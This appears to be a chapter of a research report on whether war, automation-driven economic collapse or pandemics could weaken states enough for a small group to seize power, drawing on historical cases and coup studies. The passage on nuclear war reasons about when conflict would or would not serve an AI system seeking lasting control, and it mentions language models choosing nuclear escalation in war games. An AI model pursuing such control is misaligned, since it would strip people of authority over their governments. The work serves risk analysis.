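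Other researchers reach similar conclusions about war in general. Zachary Burdette and three colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, wrote *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War* (2025), which examines several routes to war besides shifts in power:

- AI could make aggression cheaper in lives and money.
- Leaders might start a war to distract people from economic upheaval.
- An automated system might take military action by accident.
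- AI advisers might give leaders wrong or overly aggressive advice.

They judged all of these unlikely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and human oversight adds another check.

A *preventive war* is one that a state starts because it expects to be in a worse position later, as A does in the example. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used three scenarios to study whether AGI could cause one. They found the probability low in absolute terms. They also found that a state would be more likely to attack to protect its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. This makes the leading state the more likely attacker, whereas most discussions focus on the state that is falling behind.

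These judgments are careful, but nobody has observed a race to AGI between nuclear powers. A war could also start because leaders wrongly believe that a decisive advantage is close. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for deterrence than how quickly it is actually approaching. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, treat the expectation of an overwhelming first-mover advantage as a source of danger. They recommend making a country's AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, so that a rival would gain less by attacking.

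Some strategists would rather have the great powers threaten to attack each other's AI projects if they go too far. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects that approach and argues for mutual restraint and reassurance. Mueller also points out that China might not want to attack, since its leaders might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then copy the technology and put it to better use.

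AI could plausibly raise the risk of a great-power war, but the risk is low to begin with, and any increase would depend heavily on what leaders come to believe. The effects of such a war on the states fighting it are easier to study, because several great powers have lost such wars.

### What defeat did to Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary

Russia went to war with Japan in 1904 and lost almost every important battle. In January 1905 troops shot demonstrators in St Petersburg, as Petrograd was then called. In May the Japanese navy destroyed a Russian fleet that had sailed halfway around the world. Sailors mutinied on the battleship *Potemkin* in June, and a general strike in October forced the tsar to promise an elected parliament. Mutinies then spread through parts of the army.

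The monarchy survived anyway. It had made peace with Japan in September, before the worst of the unrest, and the fighting had taken place thousands of kilometres from the capital. Enough soldiers still followed orders, and in December a guards regiment from St Petersburg helped crush an armed uprising in Moscow. In 1917 the government was still at war when the capital's garrison mutinied. Ending a losing war early may therefore be one of the best ways for a state to protect itself.

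Germany's leaders waited longer. By the autumn of 1918 their army was retreating in France, and hundreds of thousands of soldiers were avoiding the front. In late October the navy's commanders ordered the fleet out for a last battle, although the government was already seeking an armistice. The sailors refused. Within two weeks, councils of workers and soldiers controlled most of the large cities. On 9 November the high command asked 39 officers from the front whether the emperor could lead his troops to retake the country, and only one said yes.

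The monarchy ended that day, but the German state did not collapse. Civil servants kept working. On 10 November the army's leadership offered to support the new socialist government in return for its help against the radicals. That agreement repaired much of the split in the elite within a day or so, and two months later it helped the government find the armed men who defeated the rising in Berlin.

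Austria-Hungary broke up completely. After years of hunger and heavy losses, national councils took over in Prague and Zagreb in late October 1918, and Hungary's new government called its troops home from the Italian front. But established politicians led most of these councils, which often took over the local offices and police. In most of the empire, several governments replaced the old one, leaving little opportunity for a small armed group to take power.

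Hungary was the exception. In March 1919 its government resigned rather than accept Allied demands for more of its territory. The Social Democrats then formed a joint government with the communist leader Béla Kun, who was in prison and whose party was four months old. This was closer to a vanguard seizure than anything in Vienna or Berlin, although Kun needed a larger party to bring him into government. His government lasted 133 days and fell as the Romanian army advanced on Budapest. Defeat in the war had made Kun's rise possible, but it had also left Hungary unable to defend itself against its neighbours.

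A victorious enemy can also prevent a revolution. In 1945 the German army kept fighting until Allied forces had occupied most of the country, and the Allies then governed it. In Japan, officers occupied the palace grounds overnight to stop the emperor's announcement of surrender. Senior commanders refused to join them, and the attempt had failed by morning. Both countries suffered far more destruction than Germany had in 1918, yet no domestic challenger took power in either.

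Smaller defeats have done less damage. The United States lost its war in Vietnam, and discipline among its troops there became very poor, but the government never lost control at home. The states that collapsed in 1917 and 1918 had been fighting for years with millions of conscripts, while their cities ran short of food. Britain and France also suffered terrible losses, but their people were better fed and their armies had the prospect of victory. Losing a war seems much more dangerous to a state than fighting one, and the danger is greatest when the war is long and the whole population suffers.

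### Why war can protect a government

Statistical research on coups suggests that war makes them less likely, contrary to what the famous revolutions might suggest. *When War Helps Civil–military Relations* (Piplani and Talmadge, 2016) examines whether conflict with another state makes a leader more or less likely to lose power to the military. It uses event history modelling, which estimates how the risk of an event changes over time and under different conditions. For example, the method can compare a government's risk of a first coup in wartime and in peacetime.

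They found that the risk of a coup falls during long conflicts between states, and found no evidence that war raises it. They argue that war closes off many of the ways elites plot and carry out coups. For instance, officers at the front have less opportunity to conspire in the capital.

A separate study by Arbatli and Arbatli suggests how large the effect might be. Using data on many countries from 1960 to 2000, they found that a country in a militarised confrontation with another state was about 60% less likely to experience a coup attempt in the following year. A 5% risk, for example, would fall to 2%. Disputes without military action had a weaker association with coups, which suggests that it matters whether the armed forces are involved.

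Part of this link may arise because leaders who already feel safe from a coup by the army are more willing to confront a neighbour. Most militarised disputes are also much smaller than a world war.

Even if war protects leaders from coups, it may not protect them from mutiny. A coup needs troops who still follow orders, so a state might be safe from one just when its soldiers are about to desert. In early 1917, Russia's generals were too preoccupied with the war to save the tsar, though the same preoccupation might have kept them from plotting against him.

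War may hold an elite together until the state starts to lose. While a war continues, officers have a common enemy and a reason to put off their quarrels. After a defeat, they have to decide who was to blame and who will bear the consequences. If the quarrel turns into a civil war, the protection against coups disappears, because coup attempts are about 82% more likely during civil wars than in peacetime. The findings on coups are therefore compatible with the revolutions of 1918.

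### Iran under attack in 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who had held the position since 1989. The supreme leader commands the armed forces and has the final word on most important matters, so losing him during a bombing campaign was a hard test for the government and could easily have split the elite.

On Polymarket, an online prediction market, traders bought and sold contracts that would pay out if the Iranian regime fell by 30 June. The price of such a contract gives a rough estimate of how likely traders think the event is. On 4 April, amid reports of explosions in Tehran and Bushehr, the price implied a 14% chance of collapse (Miller, *Current Market Trends in Iranian Regime Stability Amid Military Escalation*, 2026). The implied chance had dropped to 7% by 2 May (Orrery, *Will the Iranian regime fall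 by June 30?*, 2026) and was 1.4% on 12 June (CryptoSlate, *Will the Iranian regime fall by June 30?*, 2026).

Part of that fall happened only because the deadline was getting closer. If traders had thought the daily risk of collapse was unchanged since 4 April, the price would still have dropped to about 10% by 2 May and about 3% by 12 June. The real price fell further, so traders had also become more confident that the regime would last. On 12 June, fifteen weeks after the attack, the regime was still governing.

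The contract covered only whether the regime would lose power. According to CryptoSlate, its rule required the regime to have been "overthrown, collapsed, or otherwise ceases to govern". A government can lose control of a province or become much less able to suppress a revolt without meeting that standard. The prices are therefore poor evidence about whether the Iranian state went through a period of weakness that nobody exploited.

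Repression is one of several competing explanations for the regime's survival. In January 2026 the security forces had killed thousands of people putting down nationwide protests, so many of those most likely to rise up were dead, in prison or afraid. The crackdown had also shown that the forces would obey orders to shoot. This explanation fits the view that the loyalty of armed men decides whether a government survives.

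Another explanation is that the opposition was too divided to act. It included monarchists in exile, Kurdish parties, secular republicans and reformers who had once worked within the system. These groups disagreed about what should replace the Islamic Republic, and none had a large organised force in Tehran. If this was the main reason, the regime may have been weaker than it looked, and a better-organised challenger might have done more with the same opportunity.

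The third is that the attack led people to rally behind the government, or at least to stop opposing it for a time. Someone can hate a regime and still not want foreign powers to overthrow it by bombing, and it is hard to organise a demonstration while bombs are falling. This effect should fade once the danger passes. If unrest returned soon after the attacks stopped, that would be evidence for rallying and against the idea that repression had broken the opposition for good.

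All three may have played a part, and we can't tell how much each mattered from one country's survival over a few months. Iran is also not a great power. It had no nuclear weapons to deter the attack, and its enemies were much stronger. In those respects it faced more pressure than the United States or China probably would in a limited war, which makes its survival more impressive. But the pressure came mainly from the air and had lasted fifteen weeks at most, whereas the Russian army had been fighting for two and a half years when the Petrograd garrison mutinied. Iran's survival is good evidence that killing a leader and bombing a capital need not bring down a state, but we can learn little from it about what years of war between equals would do.

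### Why nuclear weapons change the problem

Nuclear weapons make such a war between equals less likely to take the old form. Fearon compares wars before 1945 to wrestling matches, which the bigger and stronger side usually wins. He compares a serious conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so its enemy has good reason to stop well before reaching the capital.

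A war between the United States and China over Taiwan might therefore stay limited. The loser could be humiliated and lose many ships and aircraft, and its leaders might then turn on one another, which could end in a coup or a change of government. Such a war would be much less likely to produce an army like Russia's in 1917, with millions of exhausted conscripts who no longer wanted to fight. If machines did most of the fighting, there would be fewer conscripts to mutiny.

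The war might not stay limited. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI is not about to start a nuclear war, although language models have sometimes chosen nuclear escalation in simulated war games. People could still start one. A large nuclear exchange would weaken a state at least as much as any other shock. It could destroy ministries, command centres and whole cities within hours, and might leave the surviving authorities unable to control what remained of their countries.

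A nuclear war would be a poor opportunity for an AI system, because it could destroy the data centres, power stations and grids that the system needed to keep running. Lost equipment would be especially hard to replace, since companies in a few places, including Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, make most advanced chips or the machines that produce them. A war over Taiwan could cut off much of that supply even without nuclear weapons. Mueller adds that either side might attack the other's AI industry during such a war, to put pressure on its government or reduce its military and economic strength.

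An AI system that wanted lasting control would therefore have strong reasons to avoid a nuclear war, unless it had prepared to survive one. The danger may be greater in the longer term. A nuclear war would probably leave many people alive and most technical knowledge intact. The surviving governments would be poorer and more afraid of one another, and they might rush to rebuild powerful AI with less care than before, making the new systems more dangerous than those the war destroyed.

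## Whether economic shocks from automation could break a state

An economic collapse could weaken a state without any fighting. Applied to AI, the idea is a chain of five events:

1. AI replaces workers faster than they can find other jobs.
2. Households lose income, and the government loses tax revenue just as more people need its help.
3. Protests and riots spread.
4. Those who run the state split over who should bear the losses.
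5. Soldiers and police stop acting for the government.

A small armed challenger can succeed only if the fifth event in the chain happens. During the German hyperinflation of 1923 it did not happen, and the risings in Hamburg and Munich both failed.

### How fast AI could displace workers

By late 2026, AI had not caused mass unemployment in any country. The early evidence of harm mostly concerns young people. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper on how governments might tax AI, cites a 2025 study by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors. Brynjolfsson's team estimated that employment fell 16% for early-career workers in jobs exposed to AI, while experienced workers saw no such change. That is serious for these early-career workers, but they are a small part of the workforce.

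Machines that do physical work are spreading too. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) reports that factories worldwide had 177 industrial robots for every 10,000 employees in 2024. China installed 295,045 robots that year, 54% of installations worldwide. Nearly all of these are conventional machines built for narrow tasks, and few data exist on robots that run on general AI models.

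Liu also explains why job statistics may give a late warning. In a warehouse, robots might take over moving goods while people keep picking and packing them. Everyone still has a job, so the unemployment figures don't change, but employers need fewer hours of work and wages may fall.

Economists disagree about how AI will affect the economy. The most prominent warning is the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a July statement signed by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates. It says that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. The signatories don't claim to know how this would unfold, and Fortune (2026) describes the statement as an admission that the profession is "flying blind on AI". One signatory, Daron Acemoglu, has long been sceptical of large claims about AI and productivity.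 But Guggenheim (2026) reports in *AI's Economic Reckoning* that he thinks AI will probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade.

Whether losing 10% of jobs is dangerous depends on how quickly it happens. Suppose AI eliminates 10 million jobs in a country with 100 million workers. If this takes ten years and each person finds new work within a year, about 1 million people, or 1% of the workforce, are unemployed because of AI at any time. If it takes two years and people need at least that long to find new work, nearly 10 million are unemployed by the end of the second year.

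Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect something closer to the slow case. They think AI will keep improving quickly but will transform society only as fast as people and organisations change. A company has to reorganise its work before it can replace its staff, and regulators and professional bodies often slow the change further. The economist Anton Korinek, who helped organise the July statement, fears that societies may have only a few years to adapt to AI, whereas they had decades to adapt to steam and electricity. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, the first step in the chain probably won't happen. They don't treat a slow transition as automatically safe, though, because they think institutions need serious reform to keep providing stability.

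### What falling wages would do to public finances

Most governments get more money from taxing work than from any other source, so a shift of income from workers to the owners of AI could hurt them badly. Irwin and colleagues use a formula from Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, such as machines and software, and ε reflects how much taxable work shrinks when taxes on it rise. Suppose ε is 1. If capital receives 40% of income, labour taxes can raise at most 0.6 / 1.6, or 37.5% of GDP. If capital's share rises to 70%, the maximum falls to 0.3 / 1.3, or about 23%.

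A smaller share of GDP could still be more money. If AI doubled GDP over the same period, 23% of the new total would equal 46% of the old one. A fiscal crisis would therefore require more than automation, such as weak growth, a sudden rise in spending on the unemployed, or AI companies moving their profits abroad. Irwin and colleagues stress the last of these, because software is easy to assign to a subsidiary in a low-tax country. They propose a "token tax", a surcharge on the units of text an AI model processes. Governments would collect it where customers use the model.

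A government that can borrow has time to design new taxes. The French crown fell into crisis in the 1780s when it ran out of lenders and the courts blocked reform. A similar crisis could happen with AI if its owners had enough political influence to block new taxes. In that case the split in the elite would come before the fiscal crisis and help to cause it, which reverses part of the proposed chain.

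### When machines and bank failures cause unrest

There is good evidence that labour-saving machines can cause riots. About 3,000 riots broke out in the English countryside between 1830 and 1832, according to a summary of the research in Conversable Economist (2019). Farm workers burned buildings and smashed threshing machines, which had taken away much of their winter work. They signed threatening letters as "Captain Swing", an invented leader.

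Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, compared where farmers had adopted threshing machines with where riots occurred. Parishes with machines had more riots, but farmers might have bought the machines because they were already quarrelling with their workers. So Caprettini and Voth used the share of heavy soil in each parish to predict adoption. Heavy soil suited wheat, which made a threshing machine more useful, and quarrels with workers couldn't have affected the soil. They concluded that the machines were an important cause of the unrest.

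There was less rioting where people could find other work, and the machines increased rioting more where the enclosure of common land had already made workers poor. A government facing rapid automation could therefore reduce unrest by helping people into new jobs.

The British state was never close to falling. Troops and local volunteers put down the riots, and the courts had 19 people executed and sent nearly 500 to Australia. The riots followed "Engels' Pause", which Irwin and colleagues describe as a period from about 1790 to 1830 when output per worker grew quickly but real wages stagnated. Four decades of hardship caused a great deal of anger but did not break the state. The rioters did win something, as Caprettini and Voth found in a 2017 version of their study that the affected areas adopted new technology more slowly for decades.

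Modern democracies also become less stable after financial crises. Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2015), in *The political aftermath of financial crises*, studied 20 advanced democracies, with more than 800 elections between 1870 and 2014 and over 100 financial crises. In the five years after a crisis:

- Far-right parties gained about a third more votes on average.
- Governments had smaller majorities, and parliaments split into more parties.
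- The number of anti-government demonstrations almost tripled, and violent riots doubled.

Most of these effects disappeared within ten years. They were also much weaker after other kinds of slump. The journal version, *Going to extremes* (2016), reports no similar political change after ordinary recessions or after severe economic shocks that did not involve the financial system. One possible explanation in the paper is that people blame banking crises on greed and bad policy, but more readily excuse slumps caused by outside events.

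Job losses from AI could fall on either side of that line. They would not necessarily involve a banking crisis, although one might follow if unemployed people stopped repaying their mortgages or if AI set off a market failure. Even without one, workers would know which companies had replaced them and who had become rich as a result, so they might find the losses just as hard to excuse as a bank bailout.

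A divided parliament is far less severe than the split among elites that occurred in Russia. Parties deadlocked over a budget usually still agree that the police should stop an armed group from occupying the finance ministry.

### How Albania lost its army in 1997

In Albania, a financial collapse did cause the army to collapse. After communism ended, companies offered savers enormous returns and paid existing depositors with money from new ones. Tirana Times describes people selling everything they had in 1996 to invest in these pyramid schemes. About two thirds of the population invested, according to the IMF (2000), and at their peak the schemes' debts equalled almost half of the country's GDP.

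The schemes began to fail around the end of the year. Many Albanians blamed President Sali Berisha's government, which had allowed them to grow. In February about fifty students went on hunger strike in the southern city of Vlorë, as Jacobin's *How Neoliberal Shock Therapy Brought Albania to the Brink of Civil War* (2022) recounts. At the end of the month, residents there fought the secret police. Berisha declared a state of emergency and sent the army south, but many soldiers deserted. Crowds looted the armouries the army had abandoned and took more than half a million weapons.

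By mid-March the government had lost control of the south, and order had also broken down in the capital, Tirana. Jacobin puts the death toll at 1,500, and the IMF puts it at about 2,000.

No small group used the state's weakness to take over the country. Rebel committees ran some southern towns and criminal gangs controlled others, but none had a national organisation. Berisha agreed to share power with the opposition Socialists. About 7,000 Italian-led foreign troops arrived in April, and the Socialists won an election in June. The government's strongest opponents had expected to win by voting, so they had little reason to seize power by force.

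Jarvis (2000), in *The Rise and Fall of the Pyramid Schemes in Albania*, found that the schemes' direct effects on the economy appear to have been limited, despite the political collapse that followed. The army was already weak, because conscripts lived in poor conditions and Berisha had dismissed many experienced officers. Two thirds of the population had invested, so many soldiers' families had probably lost their savings too. In an automation crisis, the size of the slump might therefore matter less than whether soldiers and police officers shared the losses and blamed the government for them.

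Albania was also one of the poorest countries in Europe, and its institutions were only a few years old. Its case makes it believable that an economic shock could break a fragile state, but there is no comparable case of a rich state.

### What slumps do to coups and democracies

Researchers have long disagreed about whether recessions cause coups. Kim (2016) argued in *Revisiting Economic Shocks and Coups* that earlier studies had mixed temporary shocks with lasting ones and relied on poor data. Four widely used sets of growth figures agreed only loosely with one another.

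Kim used changes in rainfall and temperature to isolate temporary shocks, because drought can lower a country's income for a year and army officers can't cause it. When the weather reduced growth by 6 to 8 percentage points, the probability of a coup attempt rose by about 9 to 11 percentage points. A direct comparison of growth and coups gave an increase of less than 1 point. Kim used the oil price to study lasting shocks and found that they had little effect on coups. Kim suggests that a lasting shock makes the state less worth seizing, whereas a plotter who expects the economy to recover can expect to rule a richer country.

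Although automation would bring lasting change, this evidence may be less reassuring than it seems. AI could make a country richer while making most of its workers poorer. That would improve plotters' chances, as any slump does, and also raise the value of controlling the government. None of the shocks Kim studied had both effects, so the finding about oil prices may not apply.

Kim's two estimates also differ widely, and the larger one comes from countries, most of them poor, where the weather strongly affects national income. Krishnarajan's *Economic growth and coup attempts* counts more than 460 coup attempts since the Second World War, almost all in developing countries.

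Research on civil war has had similar problems. Satyanath, Miguel and Sergenti (2004), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, used rainfall to estimate how economic growth affects conflict in 41 African countries. They found that a fall in growth of five percentage points made conflict 50% more likely the following year. Ciccone (2011), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict: A Comment*, found no relationship between rainfall and conflict in more recent data.

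The evidence that wealth protects a government is stronger. *Modernization* (Przeworski and Limongi, 1997) followed 135 countries from about 1950 to 1990 and recorded when democracies gave way to dictatorships. No democracy fell in a country with an income per person above $6,055 in 1985 dollars (roughly $18,000 today), the level in Argentina in 1975. The table shows what happened to democracies after a year of falling incomes.

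| Income per person (1985 dollars) | Years of falling income | Democracies that fell the next year | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2,000 | 107 | 12 | 11% |
| 2,001 to 6,000 | 120 | 6 | 5% |
| Above 6,055 | About 135 | 0 | 0% |

For the richest group, Przeworski and Limongi report 252 crisis years, but their detailed figures add up to only about 135. The absence of any collapse in so few years doesn't prove that the risk is zero. If the true risk were 1% a year, the chance of seeing no collapse in 135 years would still be about one in four.

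In *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis*, Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues dispute the idea that income itself protects democracies. They argue that older historical differences made some countries both rich and democratic. The link between income and democracy disappears once they allow for fixed differences between countries. If they are right, a slump that made a rich democracy poorer would not necessarily make it fragile.

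Greece's democracy fell to a military coup in 1967, when income per person was $3,176 on the same scale. After 2008 Greece lost about a quarter of its output and unemployment passed 27%, a far worse slump than any in the 1960s. Voters abandoned the established parties and there were many riots, but the army stayed out of politics. Greece was much richer by then, but wealth may be only part of the reason, because the country had also joined the European Union and its people remembered military rule bitterly.

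The United States survived an equally deep slump. Between 1929 and 1933 its output fell by more than a quarter, and about one worker in four became unemployed. In the summer of 1932 many thousands of unemployed veterans camped in Washington to demand early payment of a bonus for their service in the First World War. President Herbert Hoover ordered the army to clear them from the centre of the city. Soldiers with bayonets, tear gas and tanks drove the veterans out and burned their main camp. The troops had good reason to sympathise with the veterans, but they still obeyed. Hoover lost the election that November and handed over power peacefully in March 1933.

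Przeworski and Limongi suggest that people in rich countries have less to gain from fighting for total control, because they already live well, and more to lose from the destruction. AI might weaken both of these reasons not to fight. If most income came from a few companies and data centres, whoever controlled the government could seize much of it. People without jobs would also have less to lose from the destruction.

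### How Hitler took a German state that still worked

Germany had a similar slump but a very different result. Unemployment rose from just under 1.3 million in the summer of 1929 to more than 6 million by early 1932, and the Nazi party's share of the vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932. Liu, the source of the unemployment figures, warns against treating unemployment as a sufficient cause, because the political order was already vulnerable and the government had little money to spend. The link between lost jobs and Nazi votes was also indirect. Unemployed workers turned more often to the Communists, while many Nazi voters still had a job or small business and feared losing it.

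The elite was badly split. From 1930, chancellors governed mainly through President Paul von Hindenburg's emergency decrees, because they had no majority in parliament. In late 1932 the army held a war game in which Nazis and Communists rose at the same time during a general strike. The officers concluded that the army could not restore order everywhere, and this helped bring down the chancellor, Franz von Papen. Papen then persuaded Hindenburg to make Hitler chancellor, believing conservative ministers could control him. Hitler took office on 30 January 1933.

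The German army was still intact, and soldiers, police and civil servants obeyed orders. Their obedience to the government had defeated Hitler's coup attempt in Munich in 1923, but when he became chancellor in 1933, they obeyed him. Within two months, his government had suspended civil liberties, arrested thousands of opponents and obtained the power to make laws without parliament.

Hitler led Germany's largest party and several hundred thousand stormtroopers, so his rise was not a vanguard seizure. An AI system would have no such following of its own. But his rise shows that a slump can bring a dangerous leader to power even if the state never weakens. A loyal army protects a government from armed challengers, but it helps much less if frightened politicians invite a challenger into office.

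### Whether surplus graduates split elites

Peter Turchin, an ecologist who turned to the mathematical study of history, argues that economic change divides elites mainly through "elite overproduction", in which a society trains more people for high positions than it has positions to give them. Some of the disappointed candidates turn against the established order, and they have the education and contacts to lead movements that poor people alone would struggle to organise. Lenin, for instance, had trained as a lawyer.

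Turchin's model calculates the pressure on a state by multiplying popular discontent, competition within the elite, and the state's financial distress. Doubling all three therefore makes the pressure eight times greater. If one of them stays very low, the pressure stays low even when the others are high.

AI could increase elite competition by removing jobs, even if the number of graduates stays the same. Suppose 100 graduates compete for 80 professional posts, so 20 miss out. If AI cuts the posts to 50, the number who miss out rises to 50. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within years, according to the Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*. Many economists dismiss predictions on that scale.

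In 2010 Turchin predicted serious unrest in the United States around 2020. Large protests took place in 2020, and in January 2021 a crowd attacked the Capitol. Critics reply that one successful forecast of something as broad as "unrest" proves little, especially when a pandemic had just begun. Historians also object that Turchin has to decide what counts as an elite position and which records measure discontent. With enough such choices, a model can fit almost any past crisis.

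Another difficulty is that many countries have had large numbers of underemployed graduates for years without a revolt. Some graduates emigrate and others accept lower-paid work. To test the theory properly, researchers would have to include these cases, as Goldstone and colleagues did in their forecasting model. Disappointed graduates are also outside the group that runs the state, so a surplus of them may never lead to elite fracture.

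### States that live on AI profits

The proposed chain assumes that a government needs its citizens' work. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, considers what happens if it doesn't. Governments have depended on their people for taxes, labour and soldiers. Rulers had a reason to provide schools and extend political rights because they needed skilled workers and willing recruits. That reason would weaken if AI companies came to supply most government revenue.

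The closest existing example is a rentier state, which gets most of its income from sources such as oil. Its government can buy the loyalty of the army and other powerful groups without asking the public for much. Because accountability is weak, the rulers decide whether to share the money with everyone else. Irwin and colleagues say that most people in such states live in abject poverty, but their examples include Saudi Arabia and Oman, where governments have used oil money to give citizens a fairly high standard of living.

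Venezuela shows that such a government can survive an economic disaster. Its economy shrank by roughly three quarters in the years after 2013, and millions of people left the country. In April 2019 the opposition leader Juan Guaidó called on the armed forces to rise against President Nicolás Maduro. Few soldiers responded, because Maduro had kept most senior officers loyal by giving them control of valuable businesses. Even a slump of that size did not turn the army against the government, so unemployment alone is unlikely to do so in a state with large AI revenues.

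A state that no longer depended on its people could be harder to overthrow and less answerable to them. Kulveit and colleagues add that it might use AI to predict protests and stop them early, removing revolt as a last check on the government. The usual remedy for mass unemployment, taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income, would prevent much of the hardship that leads to unrest. But it could add to the problem, because people would then depend on the state for their living.

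The risk of a breakdown may therefore be greatest during the transition, when many people have lost their jobs but the government still relies on taxes from workers and on human soldiers. Jedlička criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. If unrest stopped that progress halfway, a government could be left without the AI revenue it had expected to use to support the unemployed.

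A state that completed the transition would have a different weakness, because it would depend on a few companies, their data centres and the AI systems running in them. Anyone who controlled those systems could threaten the state's income and its ability to govern, and so put pressure on it without a mutiny or a crowd in the capital.

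## Whether a pandemic could break a state

A severe epidemic can weaken even a state with sound finances and no enemy at its borders. Soldiers and officials fall ill or die, the economy shrinks, and people may blame the government. Illness among soldiers and police matters most directly for a seizure of power, because a government that can't assemble enough of them can't use force, even if they are loyal. Economic losses matter mainly if the government stops paying its soldiers and police. Public anger helps a small armed group only if the anger spreads to the army or divides the country's leaders.

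States have survived enormous losses of people. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of England's population in 1348 and 1349. The crown kept governing, passed laws to hold down the wages of the surviving labourers, and won a major battle in France in 1356. In a revolt in 1381, rebels entered London and killed the archbishop of Canterbury, but the government regained control within weeks. A medieval kingdom needed far fewer trained specialists than a modern state does, so its survival is only limited evidence that a modern state would survive similar losses.

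### Why unrest usually falls at first

In 1832, cholera killed 20,000 of the 650,000 people in Paris within a few months. The rich blamed the poor for spreading the disease, and many of the poor thought someone was poisoning them. In June, the funeral of General Lamarque, a popular politician who had died of cholera, turned into an armed uprising, which the army put down in two days.

*Social Repercussions of Pandemics* (Barrett and Chen, 2021) begins with this uprising, but its data suggest it was unusual. Barrett and Chen used press reports to identify 569 episodes of major unrest in 130 countries between the mid-1980s and early 2020, and matched them with a database of epidemics and natural disasters. Countries with more epidemics also had more unrest, but Barrett and Chen think this link is probably not causal, because geography or low income could cause both.

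The researchers then compared each country with itself at different times. In an average month, a country had a 1.4% chance of major unrest. Four to six months after an epidemic began, that chance was down by about 1.2 percentage points, to nearly zero. Floods had no clear effect of this kind, so the risk of infection itself may keep people off the streets. The study also found no rise in unrest over the next five years.

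These results may not apply to a great pandemic, because the average epidemic in the database killed only 163 people. COVID-19 offers a partial test, since the database didn't include it. In March 2020, Barrett and Chen's count of major unrest events worldwide fell to its lowest level in almost five years. Yet *The COVID-19 pandemic and war* reports more than 139,000 protests in 2020, 68.5% more than the year before. These figures could both be right. Barrett and Chen count only episodes large enough to cause a spike in international news coverage, so protests may have become more frequent while fewer grew into national crises.

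Governments also gained power in those months. Bans on gatherings, which would normally have caused an outcry, now had a medical justification, and foreign governments had little reason to object. *Opportunistic Repression* (Grasse, Pavlik and colleagues, 2021) studied 49 African states from January 2017 to June 2020 and found that state violence against civilians rose once shutdowns began. In Uganda the increase came mainly in districts where President Yoweri Museveni had done badly in the 2016 election. Grasse and colleagues argue that the emergency had given the government more freedom to attack the opposition, which had not become more threatening. In Lebanon, according to The Intercept (2021), the lockdowns helped end an uprising that had begun before the pandemic.

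Many people also supported their governments more than before. *Political attitude change over time following COVID-19 lockdown* describes Danish research in which trust in political institutions rose during the first three weeks of lockdown, even among unemployed people, who had the most to fear from a slump. Researchers in New Zealand found a similar rise. It is less clear how long such support lasts.

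### Whether unrest comes later

Anger might build up during an epidemic and break out once it is safe to gather again. *COVID-19 and the Potential Consequences for Social Stability* (Censolo and Morelli, 2020) looked for this pattern in 57 major epidemics between the Black Death and the influenza of 1918–20. They found only four cases in which a revolt with no evident connection to the disease took place during an epidemic. They also counted rebellions in the regions affected by five cholera epidemics and found 39 in the ten years before the epidemics and 71 in the ten years after. The number rose after each of the five.

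Censolo and Morelli call this evidence exploratory. They did not compare the affected regions with places that escaped cholera, so they can't rule out that rebellions were increasing everywhere. The periods also overlap. The paper dates the first cholera epidemic to 1817–1824 and the second to 1827–1835, so in a region that suffered both, the decade after the first includes most of the second.

Saadi Sedik and Xu (2020) reach a similar conclusion in a more elaborate study, *A Vicious Cycle*. They followed 133 countries from 2001 to 2018, through outbreaks of SARS, swine flu, MERS, Ebola and Zika. Civil disorder began to rise about 14 months after an outbreak and peaked after about 24 months. After five years it was still about 0.1 points higher on a four-point scale. They argue that outbreaks cause disorder by reducing output and increasing inequality, and that disorder then worsens both.

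The timing raises a doubt about this result. Swine flu reached 148 countries in 2009, while the other four outbreaks stayed mostly within particular regions, so what followed 2009 probably accounts for much of the pattern. The global financial crisis came that year and the Arab uprisings about two years later, and the main monthly estimate doesn't control for either. Saadi Sedik and Xu also estimate that output fell by 4.6% in the year of an outbreak. Swine flu, with about 19,000 confirmed deaths worldwide, seems unlikely to have caused a fall that large.

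Severity might explain part of the disagreement between the studies. Barrett, Chen and Li write in *COVID's Long Shadow* (2021) that the risk of a major government crisis rises in the two years after a *severe* epidemic, although Barrett and Chen's study of epidemics in general found no delayed rise. Ebola, which was far deadlier than swine flu, may be an example. Saadi Sedik and Xu cite research that found over 40% more civil violence in West Africa a year after the outbreak, though none of the three worst-affected governments fell during the epidemic.

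The IMF's *Social Unrest is Rising, Adding to Risks for Global Economy* (2022) pointed to the end of pandemic restrictions, people's fading fear of crowds, and the rising cost of food and fuel as reasons unrest could increase. In Sri Lanka the pandemic had destroyed most of the income from tourism, and the government had made matters worse by cutting taxes and banning chemical fertiliser. In July 2022 crowds occupied the president's residence and he fled the country. Parliament chose a successor within about a week, and the security forces soon cleared the main protest camp. The state still functioned, and no armed group tried to seize power.

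### Coups and armed conflict during COVID-19

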